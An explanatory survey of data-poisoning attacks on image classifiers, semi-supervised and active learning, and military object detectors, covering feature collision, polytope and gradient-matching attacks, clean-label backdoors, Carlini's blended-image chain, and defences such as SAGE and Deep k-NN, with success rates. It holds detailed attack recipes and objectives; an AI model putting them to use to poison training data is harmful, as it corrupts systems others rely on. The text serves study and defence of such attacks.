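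Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector. The defence in the 2009 paper, also called Antidote, replaces variance with a measure based on medians, which a few extreme readings barely affect. For example, the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the mean rises to 29.2 but the median stays at 12. Antidote also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. It performed about as well as the original detector on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic.

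## Correctly labelled images that change a classifier's behaviour

A careful annotator who looks at every picture keeps wrong labels out of the training set, unlike the rules that label mail and network traffic. But *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that correctly labelled pictures can still make a classifier misclassify one photograph chosen by the attacker.

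### A dog with the features of a fish

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called the image's features, written here as φ(x). To choose between two classes, the last layer computes the score w·φ(x) + c, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface that divides the feature space in two.

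Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to call a particular photograph of a fish, x*, a dog. The attacker starts from a base image b, an ordinary photograph of a dog, and looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the new image and those of the fish. It is small when the network represents the two images in nearly the same way. The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of the new image and those of the dog, and it is small when a person would see the same dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. A computer starts with the dog and alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to those of the fish and moving the pixels part of the way back towards the original. Shafahi and colleagues call the result a feature collision. It is possible because the network's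 features depend on the pixels in such a complicated way that tiny changes to many pixels can change the features a lot.

An honest annotator labels the poison "dog" because it looks like a dog. Before retraining, the network would classify it as a fish, so training corrects this error by adjusting w and c until the poison is on the dog side of the boundary. The real fish has almost the same features and is not in the training set, so the same adjustment can move it to the dog side too, with no fish label to prevent this.

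The scores of the finished poison p and the target x* can differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖φ(p) − φ(x*)‖. For example, if ‖w‖ is 2 and the features are 1.5 apart, the scores differ by at most 3. If training then gives the poison a score of 4 on the dog side, the target fish must score at least 1 on the same side, so the classifier calls it a dog even though every label in the training set is correct.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. Developers with little data often retrain only the last layer of such a network on their own pictures, which is a form of transfer learning. The training set for the last layer contained 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, plus one poison image. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, the retrained network misclassified the target every time, with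 a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and the boundary between the two classes turned by an average of 23 degrees. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The attack's 100% success rate was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so training could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally achievable. Their attacker also knew the network's parameters, though not the victim's other training images. Assuming the attacker knows the parameters is reasonable when a developer reuses a published network, but not when the developer has trained a private one.

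### When the whole network is retrained

If the developers retrain every layer, the features change too, and one poisoned image is no longer enough. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a small version of AlexNet, an older network design, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. They made a frog image whose features matched those of an airplane image. The match relied on a flaw in the early layers, and retraining on the frog image with its correct label repaired that flaw. The frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, the airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes hardly moved.

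To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

new base = γ · x* + (1 − γ) · b,

with an opacity γ of 20% or 30%. They also made many poisons from different base images. The early layers would then have to learn to separate the target from all of these at once, although each contains a trace of the target's own pixels. In practice, retraining pulled the target's features into the base class along with the poisons. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network call a bird a dog in about 60% of trials. Airplanes passed as frogs 53% of the time when the researchers picked the target at random, and 70% of the time when they picked the airplanes that the network was least sure about.

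The watermark makes it less certain that the label is correct. Shafahi and colleagues judged that a person would often fail to notice the overlay at 30% opacity but would notice it at 50%. No annotator labelled these pictures, so the researchers kept the base image's label and assumed that a person would agree with it. Later experiments rely on the same assumption and usually limit how much any pixel may change. This limit, written ε, is measured in steps on the 0 to 255 scale that computers use for brightness.

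### Optimising through somebody else's training run

Feature collision is a shortcut around the problem that the attacker really wants to solve. Suppose the attacker owns the first P images of a training set of N and adds a change Δᵢ to each. The attacker wants to

choose Δ₁, …, Δ_P so that ℓ(f(x*; θ(Δ)), a) is as small as possible,

where θ(Δ) = the θ that makes ℓ(f(x₁ + Δ₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N + Δ_N; θ), y_N) as small as possible.

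The attacker can change no pixel by more than ε and cannot alter other people's images, so Δᵢ is zero for those. The labels y₁, …, y_N are correct. The upper line describes the attacker's goal, which is to make the trained model give the answer a for the target. The lower line describes the developers' ordinary training. Together they form the two-level (bilevel) problem that every poisoner faces, limited here to small changes in correctly labelled images.

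*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains that a direct solution is infeasible for deep networks, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of training. MetaPoison, an attack by Huang and others, looks only two training steps ahead and averages over 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that even this takes as much computation as 8,900 epochs, or full passes through the training data. Feature collision takes little computation because it treats φ as fixed, which is correct only if the victim trains just the last layer.

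### Surrounding the target

An attacker who cannot see the victim's network has to compute φ on surrogates. A poison that matches the target in a surrogate's features may not match it in the victim's. Zhu and others addressed this with the Convex Polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. If the last layer puts all the poisons on the dog side, it must also put every weighted average of their features there, because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. The target therefore only has to lie inside the shape whose corners are the poisons.

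Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this method stops making progress as soon as the target is just inside the shape. In a slightly different network the target may then fall outside it. Their attack puts the target at the centre instead. For k poisons p₁, …, p_k, it minimises the sum, over all surrogates, of

‖φ(x*) − (φ(p₁) + … + φ(p_k))/k‖² / ‖φ(x*)‖².

The division keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

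In the main test, the attacker used 18 surrogate networks of six designs, and two of the eight victim networks had other designs. Each victim's last layer was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisons with an ε of about 25. With five poisons and a shortened optimisation, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, and with ten poisons 57.75%. A full run took 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope.

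These surrogates were trained on the same images as the victim's feature layers, which a real outsider could arrange only if the victim used a public dataset. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested surrogates whose training images did not overlap with the victim's, the success rate fell to 20–25%, and centring the target barely helped.

They also aimed the poisons at the average features of several pictures of the same car from different angles, because a camera rarely takes exactly the photograph that the attacker planned for. The attack then worked about 50% of the time against angles that the attacker had not used, 16 percentage points better than with a single picture, and still needed only five poisons.

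### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues wanted to poison networks that start from random values, which have no fixed features to collide with. Training moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter. If the attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label a, its gradient would move the model towards classifying the target as a. The attacker cannot choose labels, but can alter correctly labelled images of class a so that their gradients point in the same direction as the mislabelled target's.

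Let g* be the gradient that the mislabelled target would have produced, and g_P the sum of the gradients of the poisons. The attacker takes a network that has already been through training, holds its parameters still, and changes the poisons to minimise

B = 1 − (g* · g_P) / (‖g*‖ ‖g_P‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training step of size α on the poisons changes the attacker's loss by about −α(g* · g_P), so when the angle is less than 90 degrees, ordinary training on the poisons also teaches the model the attacker's answer.

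Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for small enough steps, provided the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's almost throughout. The attacker can't guarantee this, because the attack matches the gradients at a single set of parameters and the victim's training passes through many others. In Geiping and colleagues' test, the average alignment stayed positive to the end of training on the poisoned data, whereas training on clean data pushed the model away from the attacker's answer.

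The poisons also have to remain effective after data augmentation, the random shifting, cropping and mirroring that developers apply to images during training. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and an ε of 16, augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons, the success rate rose back to 91%.

The attack needs only the poisoned images and one trained network, which can be a published one. Geiping and colleagues could therefore poison ImageNet in under four hours on a graphics processor, whereas they estimate that MetaPoison would take over 500 days. With 0.05% of the images altered and an ε of 8, a newly trained network of the widely used ResNet-18 design gave the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time.

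The attack succeeded less often against network designs that the attacker had not used to make the poisons. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and an ε of 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of new ResNet-18 networks, 36% of MobileNet-V2 networks and 8% of VGG11 networks. Poisons made on all three designs together succeeded against 35% of VGG11 networks, but in that case the attacker had used VGG11. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They tried one target, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and an ε of 32. The label the attacker wanted was the service's top guess in one of five runs and among its top five guesses in all five.

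### Backdoors with honest labels

In BadNets, the attacker put a patch on training images and changed their labels so that the classifier learned to respond to the patch. An attacker who cannot change labels can still put the patch on images that already belong to the desired class, such as frogs labelled "frog". However, the network can recognise most frogs without the patch, so training on these images does little to make it rely on the patch.

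Turner and others found a way to strengthen the attack, which *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes. The attacker first alters each frog image to make a trained network as wrong as possible about it, then adds the patch. A person still sees a frog, but the frog is now hard for the network to recognise, and the patch is the easier clue.

Saha and others keep the patch out of the training data. Their attacker takes an image of an airplane with the patch on it, x̃, and creates a feature collision by altering an image of a frog to minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖² without changing any pixel by more than ε. Training on the altered frogs teaches the classifier to associate that region of feature space with frogs, so it later labels airplanes carrying the patch as frogs. An annotator has no patch to find, but the attacker still has to get the patch onto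 the airplane once the system is in use.

*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called forgetting events to choose which images to poison. During a trial training run, the attacker counts how often the network gets an image right and later gets it wrong. Images with high counts are hard to learn from their content, so a trigger on them has more influence. Wu and colleagues also favour images that the network mistakes for many different classes. The table gives success rates with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

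| Trigger | Random images | Most often forgotten | Best version of the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 37% | 72% | 82% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 53% | 71% | 85% |
| Slight coarsening of the blue colour values | 1% | 74% | 83% |

Choosing which images to alter can also make the trigger less visible. Wu and colleagues put a black patch on pictures that are already dark in that spot. They also shift colour changes to blue, which human eyes are less sensitive to.

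Their attacker chooses from all the images of a class in the training set. Someone who contributes only their own photographs has far fewer to choose from, so they may not achieve the gains in the table. In Narcissus, another recent attack, the attacker needs less knowledge. They train a surrogate on an unrelated public dataset, add images of the desired class, and search for a pattern that drives any input towards that class. In a 2026 test by Han and others, Narcissus succeeded 91% of the time with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

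### What changed when the attacks met the same conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that many published success rates depended on convenient test conditions. They rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings and ran 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets. Then they changed one condition at a time.

| Condition (success rate, %) | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Turner's backdoor | Saha's backdoor |
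|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training method, with augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (as before) | 80 | 18 |
| ε limited to 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Feature layers trained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim of a design the attacker has not used | 4 | 16 | 86 (as before) | 2 |
| Target photograph mirrored | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

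Some of these changes only bring the tests into line with normal practice. Feature collision and Convex Polytope had been tested on networks trained with an optimiser called Adam, while most developers of image classifiers used stochastic gradient descent and augmented their data. In the original transfer-learning tests, the victim network had learned its features from the same images later used to fine-tune it, which is not how developers normally reuse a network. When the researchers corrected this, Convex Polytope did better and the other three attacks did much worse.

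The limit on ε also matters because a careful annotator might discard visibly altered images, in which case the attack fails before training starts. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two such images, a feature-collision poison that began as a cat and is no longer recognisable, and a Convex Polytope airplane covered in noise.

The researchers then set up a common benchmark with ε fixed at 8. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, 25 of 2,500 images were poisons, and the attacker was given one trained network. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used that same network, and 8.5% when the victim used a different design. No attack reached 10% on unseen designs. For networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, gradient matching averaged 26% over three designs, and every other attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. (Geiping and colleagues report 30% on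 the same benchmark; the difference comes from MobileNet-V2.) On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 (32%), a difference of only three trials.

The benchmark's low figures for unseen designs come partly from its rules. Bullseye Polytope relies on having many surrogates, and the benchmark supplied only one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let feature collision use several networks and poison 250 of the 2,500 images, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on unseen designs, compared with 17% using one network.

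Few outsiders could supply 10% of a training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. They point out that an attacker who controlled a tenth of the images in one class of a thousand-class collection would control 0.01% of the whole. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet, but their method takes all its poisons from one class, and 0.05% of a thousand equal classes is half of that class. An outsider might manage this for an obscure subject with few pictures online, but it looks very difficult for dogs or trucks.

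Percentages also mislead when datasets differ in size, so the amount of poisoned data should be given as both a number of images and a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Turner's backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

### Cleaning the data with a few confirmed poisons

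Clean-label poisons are hard to filter out. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisons were distributed much like those of clean images, so filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing. They also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to limit each image's influence. This brought the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% only when it also lowered the model's accuracy by over 20 percentage points.

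Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a method for defenders who have already found some of the poison. It starts from a small set of images that an expert has verified, in their main CIFAR-10 tests two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a list of features and measures how similar each pair is, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction. Each unverified image then gets the score

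ĝ = (sum of e^(τ·s) over the verified poisons) / (sum of e^(τ·s) over all verified images),

where s is its similarity to a verified image and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. The defender removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to all twenty clean examples. If its similarity to both confirmed poisons is 0.9, ĝ is about 0.83 and the defender removes it. If that similarity is 0.7, ĝ is about 0.27 and the image stays. Twenty-two examples are too few to train a detector, and this method doesn't require training one.

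The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. For the first three attacks, the ranges cover ε values of 8, 16 and 22, with 20 trials at each.

| Attack | Success before cleaning | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus backdoor | 91% | 13% |
| Three "Wicked Oddities" backdoors, which select the images to poison | 90–94% | 27–46% |

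Against the first three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It discarded between 769 and 995 images, at most 2% of the training set. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. The retrained models lost between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest loss under gradient matching. EPIC, an older method that needs no verified examples, also held gradient matching to 5–10%, but it discarded over 19,000 images.

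Another older method, Deep k-NN, came close to SAGE on the attacks without a trigger. It removes images whose label disagrees with those of their nearest neighbours in feature space, and it held the success rates of all three attacks to between 0% and 20%. Its largest gap to SAGE was four trials out of 20. Some of these attacks evidently fail when only part of the poison is removed. Deep k-NN left most of the poisons in place, and on Tiny ImageNet SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, yet reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%.

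The two confirmed poisons are the hardest of SAGE's inputs to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but kept its label. A defender would need forensic work, or an incident that exposed some of the poison, before using SAGE. The choice of clean examples also matters. When the researchers drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find a similar number of the remaining ones, and it discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

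Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the clean examples include a poison, or if the attacker prepares for SAGE. The method relies on the poisons resembling one another. An attacker could make them more varied, which would make the confirmed poisons less useful for identifying the others, though each poison would probably also work less well.

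## Unlabelled data to which the system assigns its own labels

In semi-supervised learning, the model assigns most of the labels itself. Developers check the small human-labelled set closely, and outsiders cannot alter it. The unlabelled pool is much larger, often comes from the web, and usually enters training without human review. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) reports that the FixMatch method reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones.

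During training, the current model computes a probability for every class on an unlabelled image u. If the highest probability passes a threshold, for example 0.95, FixMatch takes that class as the image's label, ŷ(u). Training then pushes the model to give the same answer for u′, a copy of the image with strong random changes such as missing patches and shifted colours. The full loss is

average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the labelled set + λ · average of ℓ(f(u′; θ), ŷ(u)) over the pool,

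where images below the threshold add nothing and λ sets the weight of the guessed labels.

Early in training, the images most likely to pass the threshold are those that closely resemble a labelled one. They then act as labelled examples for the images that resemble them, and labels spread through the pool. This works well if chains of similar images rarely lead from one class to another, but an attacker can supply images that form such a chain.

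### A five-image chain

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, built such a series. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call one photograph of a truck, x*, a bird. Adding only that photograph to the pool achieves little, because the model will probably guess "truck". The attacker therefore also picks x′, a picture of a bird from the victim's labelled set, and adds blends of the two:

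x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*.

The chain has five images, with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A pixel with a brightness of 40 in the bird and 200 in the truck takes the values 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 along the chain. The table shows the model's confidence that each image is a bird, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.95.

| Point in training | Bird (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | Truck (α = 1) |
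|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First image passes | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Second image passes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Third image passes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Fourth image passes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Truck passes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The first image is a copy of a labelled bird, so the model soon labels it correctly. Training on it raises the model's confidence in "bird" for the next image, which is similar, until that image passes the threshold too. This repeats with each later image until the model trains on the truck as a bird. The only human label involved is the correct one on the original bird. In one run that Carlini recorded, the model learned the first image within ten epochs and began to give the target the attacker's label around epoch 80.

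His chains were much longer than five images, since a budget of 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is about 50 images. The spacing of the images affected how often the attack worked. Evenly spaced chains of this size succeeded in four of eight trials against FixMatch, while chains with three times as many images near the labelled end as near the target succeeded in seven. When he put very few images near the target, the label spread about nine-tenths of the way to the target and stopped, and all eight attacks failed. Splitting the same number of images among several chains was always worse than using one.

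### Success rates, and why better methods were easier to poison

Carlini ran eight trials for each combination of training method, dataset and budget. Each trial used a random target and a random wrong label. The table gives the number of successes out of eight. SVHN is a set of images of house numbers, and STL-10 is a set of larger photographs made for this kind of learning.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
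|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% of the time with 0.5%. The figure for any one cell is rough because it comes from only eight trials. In a larger experiment with 1,600 models, each trained less, the success rate ranged from 25% when the attacker wanted the label "horse" to about 85% for "bird" or "cat". Carlini could not explain why some images were much easier to use than others.

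Carlini contrasts the 0.1% budget with the 1% of a labelled dataset that clean-label attacks needed for the same goal. The gap is less clear, since Geiping and colleagues succeeded on ImageNet with 0.05%. It is also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters. SVHN has about 600,000 images, so 0.1% is roughly 600, twelve times the 50 used for CIFAR-10. Carlini did not test whether 50 would have been enough for SVHN.

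The same attack rarely worked against four older training methods, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at about 60%. To check whether accuracy made the difference, Carlini limited the three newer methods to between 70% and 80% accuracy by training slightly smaller networks for fewer steps, and the attack succeeded less often. He concludes that more accurate methods are more vulnerable, probably because they extract more from the unlabelled data, and that improvements in training methods will make the problem worse.

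The results from the weakened models are not fully conclusive, because shorter training also gives the label less time to spread along the chain. The finding also does not apply to every way of making a model more accurate. When the developers had 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images instead of 40, the number of successful attacks out of eight fell from five to one against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA, but stayed at seven against FixMatch. On SVHN, extra labels made little difference.

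### What the attacker has to know

The basic attack requires the attacker to know one image in the labelled set. That is realistic if the developers took their labelled images from a public collection, but not if they labelled private ones. Carlini also tested an attacker who knows none of them. When the chain started from an arbitrary picture of a bird, the truck often received a third label, such as frog. This happened because a blend in the middle passed the threshold with that label, which then spread in both directions. He made the bird end more stable by linking it to additional pictures. Even so, the attack succeeded only half the time with 1% of the pool poisoned, ten times the original proportion.

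If the developers start from a published model, the attacker can use that model to compute a picture that is very close to the truck but already labelled as a bird. The bird label then has a shorter distance to spread before it reaches the truck. This version of the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

Developers collect pictures from strangers on a very large scale. Carlini cites an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, 0.1% of which would be a million. However, that classifier learned from hashtags that uploaders chose, not from labels it assigned itself.

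### Finding the chain

Blended pictures look odd enough that even a reviewer who could not label a medical scan could reject one blended with a truck. Carlini avoided this by using a generative network to produce the intermediate pictures instead of simply blending them, and succeeded in nine of ten trials with 1% of the pool poisoned. A program can also find simple blends in minutes, because any three of them lie on a straight line in pixel space, but it would miss the generated pictures.

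His main defence watches how the model's predictions change during training. Most honest images respond to many others at once, while each image in the chain mainly follows its neighbour. Let Δₖ(u) be the change in the model's predicted probabilities for image u from epoch k to the next. For two images u and v, the defender computes

D(u, v) = the sum over epochs k of ‖Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)‖²,

plus a term comparing the final predictions. A small D means that v tends to repeat the changes in u one epoch later. The defender averages D over each image's five closest matches and removes the images with the lowest averages.

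In a typical FixMatch run, clean images averaged about 0.02, and every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The method separated the two groups perfectly whenever the attack had succeeded. When the attack had failed, it still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to rejection were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them did no measurable harm. Developers must train twice, once to find the poison and once without it. Carlini did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, and he expects later attacks to defeat it.

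### Backdoors in the unlabelled pool

Shejwalkar and colleagues came closest to a replication when they tried to plant backdoors through unlabelled images alone. Attacks designed for labelled data mostly failed. Narcissus, for example, succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 when the poisoned images came with labels, but no more than about 2% of the time when the model assigned the labels itself. Its computed pattern is easily disrupted, and random changes to the images kept the model from assigning the label the attacker needed. A small patch failed because the random changes often cropped or covered it.

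They had more success with a faint grid over the whole image. The attacker puts it on pictures that belong to the desired class, such as horses, and adds them to the pool. The model first labels the horses correctly. It then trains on horses that all carry the same grid, which is an easier clue than the shape of a horse. With at most 0.2% of the training data poisoned, or 100 images for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and training method, and between 50% and 57% of the time in the rest. The attacker needs to know the list of classes but none of the victim's data.

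Adding more poison could weaken this attack. At the largest budgets tested, up to 0.5%, the model gave some of the poisoned horses other labels, so it linked the grid to several classes. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) reports that poisoned images from the desired class are much easier to use than those from other classes, because the learning method tends to give images from other classes their true labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues also adapted Carlini's chain to backdoors, but list it among the methods that failed or brought no benefit. They did not repeat his attack on single photographs.

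*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) reported average success rates as high as 96.9% for simple backdoors in unlabelled data. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried four standard defences against the grid trigger on FixMatch and CIFAR-10. The best reduced the success rate only from 88% to 64%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.4%. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence for semi-supervised learning that filters the images and mixes triggers across them to break the link between trigger and class. The paper describes this as one of the few efforts of its kind.

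Researchers have since studied attacks on training that uses no labels. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), the attacker adds images containing a trigger to the training data of a model that only sorts its data into groups.

### Images built to be chosen for labelling

Active learning brings human labellers back, but only for the images that the model finds hardest. An existing model scores a pool of new images, people label those with the highest scores, and the developers retrain the model on them. A common score is entropy,

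H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the model's probabilities for the K classes. It is near zero when the model is sure and highest when all classes are equally likely.

In August 2025, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues) tested an attacker who makes images that the model will select. The attacker takes pictures of the desired class that the model is already unsure about and adds faint stripes as the trigger. A search program then makes many slightly noisier, blurrier or brighter versions of each picture and keeps the one with the highest entropy. Annotators label the pictures correctly, as in other clean-label backdoors.

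In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker altered 50 images in a pool of about 10,000 (0.5%), and the developers labelled 1,000 images in ten rounds. The entropy rule selected 29% of the poisoned images without the search and 89% with it. With the search, poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the newly labelled data. Random selection would have picked about four of the 50.

| Test, with the full search | Random selection | Selection by entropy |
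|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% poisoned | 16% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 20% | 48% |
| SVHN, 0.5% poisoned | 65% | 93% |
| SVHN, 1% poisoned | 84% | 94% |

The table gives attack success rates. The paper's headline figure is the 94% on SVHN, but the stripes alone account for most of it, since the attack also had a high success rate there when the developers selected images at random. A second trigger, a small patch, had no effect on SVHN.

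The attacker in these tests knew the model's architecture and its parameters just before the selection, which an input-only attacker normally does not. When Zhi and colleagues made the pictures using a different network, or the same design with different random starting values, the attack did no better than under random selection. The left-hand column is therefore the better estimate for an attacker without the model. The one realistic exception is when developers begin with a published model. The attacker then has its exact parameters for the first round, and nearly all the poisoned pictures selected by entropy were selected in that round.

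An earlier attack, described in *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021), needed less knowledge. The attacker could not see the model but could send it pictures and read the answers, as any user of a public service can. The researchers used those answers to design a faint trigger that made the model uncertain, then made the trigger brighter after deployment. The retrained models misclassified over 90% of inputs containing the trigger.

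Zhi and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also ran a test with real annotators. They sent 1,000 images, some with the trigger, to an Amazon labelling service that selects images by the model's uncertainty. The service selected every image with the trigger. The annotators gave 98.1% of those images the label the attacker wanted, and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly.

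Zhi and colleagues suggest that developers could combine several selection rules or choose among them at random, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a particular one. They did not test this. Rejecting unusual images is harder to reconcile with active learning, which developers use to find images unlike those the model already handles well.

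## Military imagery: objects placed where a camera will record them

An armed force can influence an opponent's training data without uploading anything, by changing what the opponent's cameras record. Satellites, drones and other cameras capture the force's vehicles and bases, and developers may later train a recognition system on the recordings. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an adversary who fixes patches to buildings or vehicles that the other side is likely to record. The system learns a backdoor from the recordings, and the adversary later displays the same patches to hide or disguise its equipment.

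Attackers can also use published photographs. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college, considers a French proposal to train a vehicle recogniser on open-source pictures. An attacker could release correctly tagged pictures of military vehicles, altered to mislead the recogniser, and wait for developers to collect them. This is the clean-label attack on image classifiers, applied to military vehicles. An attacker who relies on the opponent's own sensors to photograph altered objects has a harder task, because paint and stickers cannot adjust individual pixels and the opponent chooses the distance, angle and time of day.

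### A person labelled as a teddy bear

Military systems often need an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns a class to each box. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an applied physics laboratory that works on US defence projects, planted a backdoor in a common detector during training. The trigger was a bull's-eye, which someone could print on a sticker. When a person appeared with the bull's-eye, the detector classified the person as a teddy bear. It still correctly classified people without the bull's-eye and other objects with it.

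An honest annotator would label a person wearing a bull's-eye as a person. The direct way to teach a detector otherwise is to change the labels, which an attacker who controls only the inputs cannot do. Johns Hopkins APL also ran the training itself. Mike Wolmetz, a research manager there, said in an APL press release that one researcher had trained a backdoor of this kind into the laboratory's copy of a popular network in a matter of hours. He called it "completely undetectable, for now", referring to the difficulty of finding a backdoor in a finished network. The experiment did not address how an attacker would get the necessary data past the people who label an opponent's images.

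The sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and others used were also physical triggers, but a face scanner normally records its subject from close by, whereas a vehicle may occupy a few dozen pixels in a drone or satellite image.

### Tanks, trucks and wrong labels

Liezenga and colleagues tested a backdoor attack using images of military vehicles. They gathered 1,456 public pictures showing 2,438 objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Their attack was a version of BadDet, which Chan and others published in 2022. Like BadNets, it adds a small patch to images and changes labels, in this case to "military truck".

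The researchers blended the patch into each picture at 80% opacity. For the attack tests, they put the patch in the top left corner, not on a vehicle, and varied its width from 10 to 50 pixels. The table gives the range of results across the nine patch sizes. The researchers measured the F1 score on clean pictures. It combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects the model finds.

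| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 95% |
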